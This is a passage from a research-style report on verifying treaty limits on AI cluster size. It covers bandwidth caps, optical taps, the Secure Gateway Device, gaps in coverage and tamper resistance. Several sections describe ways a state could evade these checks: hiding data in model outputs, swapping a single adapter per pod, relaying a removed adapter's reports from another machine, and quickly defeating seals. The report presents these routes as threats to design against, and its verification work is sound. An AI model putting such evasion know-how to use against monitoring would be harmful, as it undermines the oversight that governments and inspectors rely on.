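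Sending the raw signal elsewhere for analysis is also difficult. *Distributed Fiber Monitoring on a Coherent DSP ASIC* (2026) discusses this problem for coherent transceivers, a more complex type used mainly on longer links, such as those between data centres. The connection from the module to the switch is too slow to carry the raw signal, data formats differ between vendors, and the signal could expose sensitive information. The paper therefore favours analysing the signal inside the module.

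### Slow modules, signed identities and fibre counts

The simplest restriction would be a transceiver that can't run fast. Manufacturers have long sold optical Ethernet modules for 100 Mb/s and 1 Gb/s. A 1 Gb/s module at a pod's only exit would match Lucid Computing's cap for one rack, but it wouldn't slow the Covenant-72B method. A 100 Mb/s module would make that method about five times slower, and loading Llama 3.1 405B would take 18 hours. A cap of 5 Mb/s would need a token bucket in another device, because ordinary modules don't run that slowly.

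Each pod in the example data centre has 64 outside connections, so the operator would first have to merge them into one link. Technicians can also swap a module in seconds. To prevent this, the verifier could seal the module in place, or the port could work only with that module.

A port can identify a transceiver by its serial number, but serial numbers are easy to copy. A transceiver with a secret key could instead sign a random number, as the accelerators in a fixed set would. The signature would show that the transceiver is genuine, but not which switch it is plugged into or where the fibre leads.

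Transceivers also detect whether light is arriving, so their readings could be used to count active fibres. This count reveals little about cluster size, because the example data centre has 2,048 active leaf-to-spine fibres whether its accelerators share one network or form 16 separate ones. The count is more useful at a pod's boundary. If the rules allow a pod only one fibre to the outside, a second active one is a violation regardless of its speed.

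Most modules send and receive on separate fibres, so an operator can also make a link one-way by leaving out the return fibre. This could let a model into a pod without letting gradients out. Ordinary network software waits for replies, so the operator would need special software for a one-way link. Scher and Thiergart considered one-way traffic between groups of accelerators and expected it to need custom equipment. They were unsure how easily a prover could fake compliance.

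### Co-packaged optics

Some new switches have no separate transceiver to restrict. Their manufacturers put the parts that convert electrical signals to light in the same package as the switch chip, a design called co-packaged optics. This saves power because the electrical signals travel a shorter distance. 张's *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！* reports that Nvidia announced full production of its Spectrum-X Photonics switches in August 2026. The lasers remain in separate modules, each of which supplies several connections, so the switch needs 75 per cent fewer lasers.

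Switches with co-packaged optics (CPO) are still in limited supply. In July 2026, the market research firm TrendForce found that Nvidia was shipping them to selected partners and Broadcom in small numbers. It warned that a shortage of optical parts and packaging capacity could slow growth (Telecompaper, *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*). The cloud company Lambda has announced what it calls the first large-scale deployment, with more than 10,000 accelerators in Quebec (Photonics Online, *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*). Other operators may first choose near-packaged optics, which place the optical parts close to the chip but outside its package. Analysts expect sales of these products to continue until the end of the decade, according to *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground* (James, 2026).

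With co-packaged optics, a verifier can't install a slow module at the switch, although the adapter at the other end of the fibre may still use one. The switch itself would have to limit the speed. Taps would still work, because the fibres leave the switch.

The same technology may spread to accelerators. The company Lightmatter has shown co-packaged optics in an accelerator tray as well as a switch tray, according to Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026). If fibre replaces copper in scale-up networks, taps could reach traffic that is now very hard to copy.

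### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch directs light from one fibre into another without reading the packets. *COUDER* (Teh, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a network in which these devices replace the spine switches. Fibres run from every pod to the optical switches, whose settings determine which pods connect directly. Changing the settings takes tens of milliseconds.

In the example data centre, the operator could keep the spine switches and put optical switches between them and the leaf switches. Sixteen 256-port optical switches would be enough, each with 128 ports for fibres from the leaf switches and 128 for fibres from the spine. One setting would join all 2,048 accelerators in a single network, while another would give each pod its own two spine switches. Technicians could also change the layout by moving fibres, but optical switches would let the verifier control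 it from 16 sealed boxes. *Opus* (2026) lists an optical switch from the company Coherent with up to 300 × 300 ports, so devices of this size exist.

If the prover gained control of the settings, it could reconnect the pods in less than a second. A safer design would leave out the hardware for forbidden connections. To save money without losing performance, *ACOS* (2026) proposes building training networks from arrays of small, cheap optical switches that can make only some of the possible connections. A verifier could use the same approach to restrict which pods can ever connect. Pods can also relay data for each other, so the verifier would have to count every pod that traffic can reach, including indirectly.

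An optical circuit switch connects two fibres at full speed or not at all, so prompts and answers would need a separate route with a bandwidth cap.

Requiring the verifier to approve each change might not delay much work. In simulations by Teh and colleagues, changing the connections once a day was enough for about 20 per cent more throughput than a fixed network of the same cost. The simulations used one day of traffic records from Facebook's databases, web search and data processing, so the result may not apply to AI training.

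### Passive and active taps

A passive tap is an optical splitter that sends most of the light to its destination and a small share to a monitoring device, without interrupting the traffic. An active tap receives the traffic, copies it and sends it on. It can therefore delay packets or rewrite parts of them, but if the tap fails, the link fails too. nacicankaya recommends active taps for north-south traffic, where volumes are low and short delays matter less, and passive taps for the much faster traffic among accelerators.

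A splitter takes some of the light that the receiver needs. A loss of 3 decibels (dB) halves the light. Diverting 10 per cent loses the receiver about 0.5 dB, plus up to 0.3 dB from imperfections and from joining the fibres. The monitoring device has to read a signal a tenth as strong as the original.

Single-mode fibre works best for taps that split off part of the light. Its core is about 9 micrometres wide, so light can take only one path through it, and its links can usually spare 10 per cent of their light for a tap. At 400 Gb/s, a sensitive receiver can read the diverted light if the laser is strong enough.

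Multimode fibre has a core about 50 micrometres wide, which lets light take many paths and blurs the signal over distance. Operators use it on short links because its lasers are cheaper. nacicankaya calculates that a tap could divert only 5 per cent of the light on these links, and only if the cables run directly between devices without patch panels. No suitable amplifier exists for the faint copy, so an operator would probably have to install single-mode transceivers and fibre before adding taps.

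Even on single-mode fibre, taps could make the network less reliable. Meta's measurements show that some of its optical links already receive little light, and nacicankaya expects a loss of 0.5 dB to cause noticeably more failures across a large network. A brief interruption on one link can disrupt a whole training job. Faster links, such as 1.6 Tb/s links, would probably also need an amplifier for the diverted signal.

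Copper can't be split passively. A tap has to reconstruct the electrical signal, which may have lost up to 45 dB at the newest speeds. Switch chips already do this, as do retimers, which restore a weakened signal partway along a link. To use a switch chip as a tap, its vendor would have to redesign it to copy selected traffic to a monitoring port. This would take little space on the chip and wouldn't delay the original traffic. To use a retimer, its vendor would have to add an output for the bits it recovers, and each retimer would add about 60 nanoseconds of delay. nacicankaya expects either approach to need at least a year before manufacturing could start.

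### Sampling what the taps copy

Taps on fast links produce too much data to store in full. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a tap on a 100 GB/s connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. They suggest keeping random samples, which a secure computer could compare with the prover's account of its work. No one has yet worked out how to tell from such samples whether a cluster ran only the declared program.

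A bandwidth cap is easier to check because the verifier only has to count bytes, which is possible even if the traffic is encrypted. If the rules allow no traffic on a fibre between pods, any data on it is evidence of a violation.

nacicankaya proposes putting splitters on all 256 fibres that connect a unit of 256 accelerators to the others. An optical circuit switch would select one fibre at random for monitoring. Suppose a pod sends one of its 11 GB Covenant-72B updates every three minutes, always over the same fibre. A monitor that moves randomly among the 256 fibres would detect one about every 13 hours on average. This assumes that the monitor counts all the traffic on the selected fibre and can distinguish the update from permitted traffic.

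### What taps would cost

nacicankaya estimates the cost of the parts as a share of the whole data centre, including its accelerators. The calculations use xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 accelerators and cost about $9.3 billion, or roughly $12 million for every 256 accelerators.

| Traffic | Share of data-centre cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| North-south | Under 0.01% | $885,000 for about 150 programmable chips and 300 transceivers, with 100 times the expected traffic |
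| Storage | 0.3–0.5% | $35,000–60,000 per 256 accelerators, with fingerprints of all traffic |
| Compute, optical links only | 0.2–1.5% | $25,000 per 256 accelerators at the low end, with random samples |

The compute estimate is lowest for links between units of 256 accelerators. Tapping links inside a unit costs more, partly because the operator may have to replace multimode transceivers. The storage network may also need new transceivers, at about $40,000 per 256 accelerators, which would raise the cost of tapping it to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. None of the estimates includes the cost of the physical security needed to stop the prover from routing traffic around the taps.

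These are estimates from component prices, not quotes for a finished system. The north-south figure is probably the most reliable, because the traffic is modest and similar equipment is already in use. For example, the German stock exchange has dozens of devices that record trading traffic with precise timestamps.

For taps on compute networks, supply may be a bigger obstacle than price. nacicankaya calculates that if the world's accelerators reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s, covering them could take about 390,000 optical circuit switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 of these switches in 2023, and one forecast puts annual production at just over 50,000 by 2029.

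### The Secure Gateway Device

Naci Cankaya, who published the cost estimates as nacicankaya, also helped design an active tap for north-south traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, call it the Secure Gateway Device. It would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world, and would process outgoing traffic as follows:

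1. The prover and the verifier each supply random numbers, which the device combines so that neither side controls the result.
2. The device uses the combined numbers to overwrite parts of each packet's header that could hide a message. It keeps a record of the changes so that connections still work.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
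4. It computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each group of packets and sends it to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives.
5. The prover stores the original data. The verifier later selects some hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks the result.

If 0.1 per cent of the prover's records were false, checking 3,200 random hashes would have about a 96 per cent chance of revealing at least one. Storing a year of outgoing data for 100,000 accelerators would take about 1,260 petabytes and cost about €22.5 million in hard drives. Cankaya and colleagues consider this a pessimistic estimate because it assumes very inefficient storage.

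The device has been simulated but not built. The simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 Mb/s, some 2,500 times slower than a single 100 Gb/s link. Other researchers have built equipment that rewrites headers at 100 Gb/s, so the speed looks achievable, but nobody has shown that the complete design works or resists attack.

The largest remaining gap is that a prover could hide data in the AI model's answers. Repeating the same computation can give slightly different results, and a prover could use these differences to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Across 200,000 busy accelerators, that is 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A pod of 128 could send only about 26 kb/s. At that rate, one 11 GB update would take about 40 days, which is far too slow for pods to train together.

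The device is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the work itself. All 2,048 accelerators in the example could train together without sending a gradient across a north-south link. To help enforce a cluster-size limit, there would have to be a device at the exit of every pod and no other connection between pods.

### When detection is enough

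Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish between checks that detect prohibited work and hardware controls that limit what chips can do. A tap is a check, even when it covers every link, because somebody has to examine its records and act on them. A bandwidth cap is a hardware control and slows the traffic immediately.

Detection can be enough to stop a long training run, but only if inspectors get the records in time and have the authority to intervene. DeepSeek-V3's training took almost two months. If a tap revealed a similar run within a day, inspectors would have weeks to demand an explanation or have the power cut off.

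A bandwidth cap can slow a violation that would otherwise finish before anyone could respond to an alarm from a tap. Over one 400 Gb/s link, a pod could send out all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in seconds, while a cap of 5 Mb/s would stretch the transfer to 15 days. A cap would also be more useful than a tap if a government decided to break the agreement openly, because the government would first have to remove or defeat the cap, while a tap would only record the violation. The verifier could combine the two by placing a splitter on the fibre just beyond the cap and checking that traffic stays below the permitted rate.

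## Which traffic does each placement miss?

A limit works only on data that passes through the device applying it. Accelerators in the same rack exchange most of their data over scale-up links, which bypass the network adapters, the scale-out switches and usually the optical fibres. A limit inside the accelerator covers those links, but it doesn't cover chips that companies have already installed.

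The table assumes that every device of a given kind has the limit or tap and works as designed.

| Traffic | Accelerator | Network adapter | Scale-out switch | Optical link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up links over copper, as in an NVL72 rack | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Scale-up links over fibre, as between parts of a TPU pod | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Scale-out network | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, except copper cables |
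| Direct cables between servers | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered if the cable is a declared fibre |
| Storage network | Covered | Only if storage adapters have the limit | Only if storage switches have it | Only if storage fibres have it |
| Management network | Covered | Usually missed | Only if management switches have the limit | Usually missed |
| Links to other sites | Covered | Covered | Covered at the exit | Covered at the exit |
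| Scale-out traffic of accelerators already installed | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The accelerator covers so many rows because all its data has to leave over its own links, whichever network carries it. Coverage at the other placements depends on how the data centre is wired.

### Links inside racks and TPU pods

Nvidia planned to release its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack in the second half of 2026. According to Lockwood, the rack's 72 accelerators have about 250 TB/s of bandwidth over NVLink and 28.8 TB/s through network adapters. A limit in the adapters or scale-out switches would therefore miss the NVLink links, which have almost 90 per cent of the capacity. Optical taps can't copy traffic on copper cables, and a 72-accelerator rack of this type contains about 5,000 of them. The NVLink switches inside the rack handle the NVLink traffic, so their partitions could restrict it.

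Nvidia's next rack, Kyber, was due in 2027 with 144 accelerators. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis expects it about a year later and says Nvidia has also dropped a plan to join two 72-accelerator racks (ServerNews, *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2*, 2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports that the cause was a problem with a large circuit board inside the rack. Nvidia responded that its roadmap was intact but didn't address Kyber (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia's largest scale-up network will probably stay at 72 accelerators through 2027.

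A treaty that limits the number of chips in a cluster needs to define "chip". Nvidia used to call the Vera Rubin rack NVL144 because each of its 72 accelerators contains two large processor chips. Without a definition, a limit of 144 chips could allow one rack or two, depending on whether each accelerator counts as two chips or one.

Google's scale-up networks are over a hundred times larger. A pod of its Ironwood TPUs has 9,216 accelerators. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives a pod size of 9,600 for the next training model, TPU 8t. Google announced TPU 8t in April 2026, but Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, has listed it as "coming soon", so Ironwood better represents what is already running. Each TPU 8t has 19.2 Tb/s of bandwidth for links inside the pod and 400 Gb/s for the scale-out network, a ratio of 48 to 1, according to ITPro's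 *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

A scale-out limit could still separate one TPU pod from another. Google's new Virgo network can join more than 134,000 TPU 8t accelerators, or about 14 full pods. But nacicankaya warns that a developer could complete a frontier training run inside one pod without any data crossing a tap on the scale-out network.

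Parts of a TPU pod are easier to reach because fibre joins its larger blocks. TPU 8i, Google's version for serving and reinforcement learning, has up to 1,152 accelerators in 36 groups of 32. Copper cables connect the boards within a group, and optical circuit switches connect the groups. A verifier who controlled those switches could split the pod into its 36 groups, and taps on the fibres could copy the traffic between them. Neither measure would cover traffic within a group.

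### How much training fits inside

The number of operations a system can perform is its top speed, multiplied by the running time and by the share of the top speed that the job achieves. For a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for that share. Wccftech lists a training speed of 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second for each Rubin accelerator at FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. A rack of 72 could therefore perform:

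72 × 17.5 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 operations.

The same calculation gives very different results for other scale-up networks:

| Scale-up network | Accelerators | Operations in 100 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 5.5 × 10^22 | 500 years |
| Nvidia Blackwell rack | 72 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 22 years |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 6.3 years |
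| Google TPU 8i pod | 1,152 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 years |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 67 days |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 48 days |

Some of these speeds are calculated from other figures. The Blackwell speed is based on Tom's Hardware's report that a Rubin accelerator trains 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell one. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists 121 × 10^18 operations per second for a TPU 8t pod using four-bit numbers. The table uses half that speed because Gupta and Mugazambi say four-bit numbers double the chip's speed. The TPU 8i speed is based on the assumption that the same ratio applies. The Ironwood speed is based on ITPro's report that TPU 8t is about 2.8 times as powerful as Ironwood.

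*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models advanced the frontier and some used considerably fewer operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

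One Ironwood pod could therefore supply enough computation to train most of these models in 67 days, although this doesn't mean that Anthropic trained any of them in a single pod. If a treaty applied its limit only in the scale-out network and treated a full TPU pod as one permitted unit, the limit would not prevent a training run of that size.

The most capable models may still be too large to train quickly in one pod. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27. Nesov assumes that both use 16-bit numbers. If 16-bit numbers halve a TPU 8t's speed compared with FP8, one pod would need about 290 days to train the first model and almost four years to train the second. A developer who wanted to finish sooner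 would have to connect several pods, and a scale-out limit would then matter.

A single Nvidia rack is much less of a risk at 10^26 operations, but it could reach 10^25 in about 230 days. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10^25 as the threshold for regulating models from large developers. Memory wouldn't rule out such a run. The rack's accelerators have 288 GB each, or 20.7 TB in total, enough to train a model of about 2.6 trillion parameters at eight bytes per parameter. But Nesov estimates that Rubin is 4.4 times slower with 16-bit numbers than with FP8, so a 16-bit run would take almost three years instead of 230 days.

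Several racks together come closer to frontier training than a single rack does. Nvidia's standard block of eight Vera Rubin racks could perform 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The racks exchange data through adapters and switches, so a limit enforced in either could stop them from training a model together.

A limit on the number of accelerators can also quickly become too generous as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 H100s could perform about 8.8 × 10^23 operations in 100 days. One Vera Rubin rack, with 72 accelerators, could perform five times as many. A limit on the pod's total operations per second, like the one Petrie and colleagues propose, would account for faster chips but not for better algorithms, which McCandlish credits for much of the recent progress. backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for agreements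 that rely on monitoring computing power. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require.

### Other paths that inspectors have to check

Adapters can connect servers directly by cable, without a switch, which is a normal way to build some networks. In a pod of TPU 8t accelerators, for example, each accelerator connects to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid and passes along data meant for more distant ones. A verifier that relied only on switch reports would miss a direct cable, so inspectors have to account for every port on every server. In the example data centre, they would have to check 2,048 fast adapter ports and 1,024 ports for storage and outside traffic, a total of 3,072, plus the management ports.

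The storage network is harder to restrict because operators need it to be fast. Google connects its TPU 8t racks to Virgo for traffic among accelerators, and to a separate network called Jupiter for storage and other services. The accelerators can exchange data with storage without involving the server's main processor. A cap on Virgo alone would leave the Jupiter connection at full speed. The verifier would have to know which pods can write to the same storage system, and cap or record that traffic.

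Management networks are slower, but still much faster than a strict cap. Their ports commonly run at 1 Gb/s, so the 16 servers in an example pod would have a combined 16 Gb/s, which is 3,200 times a cap of 5 Mb/s. This traffic usually travels over copper and doesn't pass through the adapters that serve the accelerators. Operators need the management network, but they could route its traffic through the same boundary device as the pod's other outside traffic.

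Traffic between sites is easier to locate. Only a few fibres leave most data centres, and nacicankaya considers them the best place for complete monitoring, provided the building has no other connections. But they are a poor place for the only bandwidth cap. By nacicankaya's estimate, a site with 200,000 accelerators needs about 600 Gb/s to serve users, which is enough to send an 11 GB update from the Covenant-72B method in 0.15 seconds. Each pod would therefore still need its own cap. This matters for large developers, because Google says its software can spread one training job across more than a million TPUs in several clusters.

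Ordinary network equipment also works with AI servers, and general suppliers sell it for many other purposes. The verifier's inventory therefore has to include every device with a network port, even servers without accelerators, because these devices can relay data between pods.

For all these paths, nacicankaya recommends separate physical networks where possible, because a cable's route is better evidence than the address in a packet. Several taps along a route can also help reveal traffic that takes an unexpected path. Most of this work was unnecessary in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype because it had only a single link between two servers.

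### Accelerators already in use

The main gap in placing the limit in accelerators is that a hardware limit in new chips would cover none of the existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Petrie and Aarne expect unrestricted accelerators to remain useful for frontier training for years after restricted ones go on sale.

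Network equipment could cover many of these chips much sooner. Covering the whole stock would take about 158,000 boundary devices with pods of 128 accelerators, or around 20 million restricted adapters at one per accelerator. The approach also suits older servers better than new racks, because NVLink joins only eight accelerators in a typical H100 server. Data for a ninth has to use the scale-out network, where an adapter or switch can limit it. A Vera Rubin rack can perform about 80 times as many operations as that server before any data has to leave the rack.

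Baker and colleagues similarly conclude, about verification in general, that devices outside the chip could be added to existing accelerators, while a system that relies on features inside the chip might require owners to replace insecure accelerators. However, the strongest outside devices would need redesigned hardware next to the chip, so they would lose some of this advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether outside devices could cover every kind of older accelerator.

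All of this depends on inspectors finding the accelerators and getting into the building. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total, although it searched only for large sites.

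### Which placements complement each other

Accelerator limits and boundary devices have nearly opposite gaps. Accelerator limits can restrict scale-up links in new racks and TPU pods, while boundary devices can restrict older servers that depend on the scale-out network. A country could install boundary devices first and keep them while restricted accelerators gradually replace older accelerators. Neither would cover older accelerators in a building that inspectors didn't know about.

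In Nvidia racks, network adapters and NVLink switches would also complement each other. The switches could divide the rack into smaller groups, and the adapters could limit the traffic leaving each group. This would need no change to the accelerators, but the verifier would have to control both sets of devices. In a TPU pod, optical circuit switches could divide the pod instead, but not its smallest blocks, where the links are copper.

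Adapters and scale-out switches overlap much more. Both cover traffic between racks and miss traffic inside them. Using both still has some value, because an adapter limit applies to direct cables, and a switch's port reports can reveal an adapter that the owner never declared. Optical taps also miss scale-up traffic, as switches do, so adding taps would mainly help the verifier check that the switches work.

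If nobody can limit the links inside a large pod, nacicankaya suggests relying on taps on the storage and outside-facing networks. Storage taps could record the large dataset that a training run has to read and the copies of the model that developers normally save as it learns. Outside-facing taps could record the instructions that must reach the accelerators to start the run, along with anything that leaves the site. Together, the taps could provide evidence of training inside a 9,216-accelerator pod, but they wouldn't slow the training.

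## How well does each device resist tampering?

A determined state could probably defeat any of these devices given enough time alone with it. Accelerators are hard to replace because they do the computing that the state wants. Network devices are easy to replace, but each pod needs so few at its boundary that inspectors could watch every one.

### A state that owns the building

The assumed opponent is the government of the country where the data centre is located. It controls the building and the technicians, can buy or make spare parts, and has laboratories that can take chips apart. Scher and Thiergart plan for such a well-resourced state. nacicankaya also assumes a highly capable attacker, but one that lets the verifier install equipment and cheats only in secret.

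Petrie and Aarne distinguish secret cheating from open cheating. It may be enough for tampering to leave traces if a state is cheating secretly, because it wants to appear compliant. But traces won't deter a state that cheats openly, so the device itself has to prevent tampering or make it very costly.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a state could alter individual chips in a specialised laboratory but couldn't afford to alter thousands. It recommends that attacks leave evidence inspectors can find later, following the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) approach to inspecting nuclear sites. The cost argument is weaker for cluster-size limits, where, O'Gara and colleagues warn, a few altered devices could carry gradients between pods. In the data centre with 2,048 accelerators, 16 altered devices might be enough.

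### The devices compared

The table uses the same data centre. A boundary device is a two-speed device or traffic shaper at a pod's only exit.

| Device | Number | Swapping the part | Changing the software | Secret key | What inspectors could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 2,048 | Helps only if the state has unrestricted accelerators | Requires signed firmware or a way around the signature check | Essential | Very little without laboratory tests |
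| Network adapter | 2,048 | An ordinary card removes the limit | As for the accelerator, if the verifier controls the settings | Essential for group keys and signed counters | A different card, but not an altered chip |
| Switch | 96 | An ordinary switch removes the limit | The operator can change today's settings | Needed for signed reports | Moved cables, but not changed settings |
| Boundary device | 16 | An ordinary cable removes the limit | A mechanical selector needs little software; a shaper needs more | Not needed if inspectors check the device in person | A new device, cable or selector position |
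| Slow transceiver at a pod's exit | 16 | A fast module removes the limit | Little to change | Needed only to prove identity | A broken seal or different module |

### Replacing the part

A limit built into an accelerator still applies after the accelerator is moved, so a state can't form a large cluster by taking restricted accelerators to a secret building. It could discard them, but it would lose their computing power. This protection lasts only while unrestricted accelerators are scarce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that protected accelerators could prove they are all still networked together, which would show that nobody had moved some of them to another site.

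Restricted network equipment is easier to replace, because ordinary cards, switches and transceivers can do the same job without the limit. Petrie and Aarne note that Amazon already uses its own adapters in its NVL72 systems, and a state could swap a restricted card for an ordinary one just as easily.

The state might need to replace only one adapter per pod. In a server with eight fast adapters, seven restricted ones could collect the pod's gradients, and an ordinary eighth could send them to another pod. The ordinary adapter would have far more bandwidth than the Covenant-72B method needs. Group keys wouldn't prevent this, because that adapter doesn't have to decrypt the pod's traffic.

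The verifier might notice that the original eighth adapter had stopped reporting. Petrie and Aarne suggest that protected accelerators regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody investigates any that stop. Adapters could do the same. However, the state could plug the removed adapter into another machine and keep it reporting from there. Inspectors would have to confirm that each adapter was still in its server, or the accelerators would have to be designed not to work without their assigned adapters.

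### Signed firmware and secret keys

Secure boot makes it harder to replace a device's firmware. The manufacturer signs each version, and the device uses a stored public key to check the signature every time it starts. If the signature isn't valid, the device refuses to run the firmware. Rollback protection also makes it refuse older versions, so the state can't reinstall one with a known flaw.

Hardware security features protect better against remote attackers than against people with physical access to the device. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 has security features meant for cloud computers shared by several customers, but they don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have broken hardware protections from several leading companies, sometimes working alone and with little money.

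Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but hardware flaws usually remain until someone replaces the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The same number of accelerators, in pods of 128, would need only 31,250 boundary devices, so flaws in those devices would be much easier to correct.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protection against state attackers, tells buyers to agree on an accelerator's tamper protection with its manufacturer before the chip's design is final. Baker and colleagues point out that this can conflict with the manufacturer's commercial aims, because stronger security may slow the chip or delay its release. They suggest separate verification hardware, whose designers can put security first.

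Many of the proposed limits also depend on secret keys. If the state copied the key from one accelerator in a fixed set, an unrestricted machine could pose as a member and pass data to other pods. A copied adapter key could let the state forge traffic totals. Scher and Thiergart's two-speed device avoids this problem because inspectors can see whether its selector is in the slow position.

A device can also avoid storing its key permanently. A physically unclonable function measures small, unique differences in the hardware and calculates the key from them when needed. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring a conductive mesh in the wall of the device's enclosure, so that cutting the wall would change the key. This needs no battery, but calculating the key could take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. They would therefore add sensors that react within milliseconds.

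### Seals that show tampering

A tamper-evident seal should show whether anyone has opened a case. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested ordinary seals and defeated every one, in four minutes on average. The fastest attack took three seconds and the slowest two hours. In most cases the team opened the seal, closed it again and repaired the damage. Expensive seals were hardly better, as each extra dollar added less than a second to the time needed to defeat them.

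*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports quick, simple ways to defeat all 79 types of seal it covers, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security. The slides for *ShmooCon talk 2010* describe a larger study of 244 seals, 19 per cent of which had a role in nuclear safeguards.

The newest of these studies is from 2010, and the researchers thought better seals were possible. The study of 79 types concluded that small, cheap changes could greatly improve many of them. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, also blamed the way people used seals, and noted that few seem designed for disarmament. One remedy is to attack a seal during its design. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) describes an improved adhesive seal that an American laboratory developed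 for the IAEA this way, although the process costs more and takes longer.

At the Los Alamos average, one person could open and reseal all 16 boundary devices in just over an hour. A seal is therefore weak evidence against tampering unless a camera also films it. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with continuous video, which many data centres already record. They think a state would struggle to tamper with a large share of the accelerators unnoticed, but a state that needs to alter only one device per pod would find it much easier.

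### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that detect a break-in and a battery that keeps them working when the power is off. If the sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure may erase the secret keys or permanently disable the chip, for example by discharging a capacitor through its circuits. Manufacturers could add capacitors to existing accelerator designs. Another way to disable the chip is to permanently change thousands of tiny connections inside it, but this would have to be part of the original design.

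Small security devices already use such enclosures. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. They think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but can't estimate how hard or expensive this would be.

Accelerators are harder to enclose because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure has to let air or cooling liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. An enclosure around a whole server or rack would be quicker to develop, but it would contain more parts that might fail, and opening it for repairs would weaken its security. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few failures.

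A traffic shaper that carries about 1 Gb/s should produce far less heat and be easier to enclose. However, destroying it would do little to punish a state that cheats openly. The state could replace the shaper with an ordinary cable, whereas destroying an accelerator would deprive the state of computing power. Enclosures for network devices are therefore most useful for protecting keys and revealing secret tampering.

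### Why a small number of devices helps

The main reply in favour of network limits is that inspectors can examine every important device. If the state has altered 16 of the 2,048 accelerators, one in each pod, inspectors who examine 100 at random have about a 55 per cent chance of choosing at least one altered accelerator. For a 95 per cent chance, they would need to examine about 350, which would cost around $10.5 million if each test destroyed a $30,000 accelerator. The same calculation applies to the 2,048 adapters, although they would be cheaper to replace.

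Inspectors could examine all 16 boundary devices, compare them with approved samples, keep a camera on each, and seal each one together with its cables. Switches fall between boundary devices and adapters in tamper resistance. In the original layout, a single altered spine switch could connect all the pods. A small random sample would probably miss that switch, so inspectors would have to check nearly all 96.

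These figures depend on an examination always revealing tampering, which is more plausible for a moved selector than for an altered circuit. They also depend on no other fast path leaving the pod. Baker and colleagues would routinely inspect a random sample of tamper-evident enclosures. They note that the state's own representatives could accompany the inspectors, as in nuclear arms control, to make sure the inspectors don't steal secrets or damage anything.

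### Devices that neither side has to trust alone

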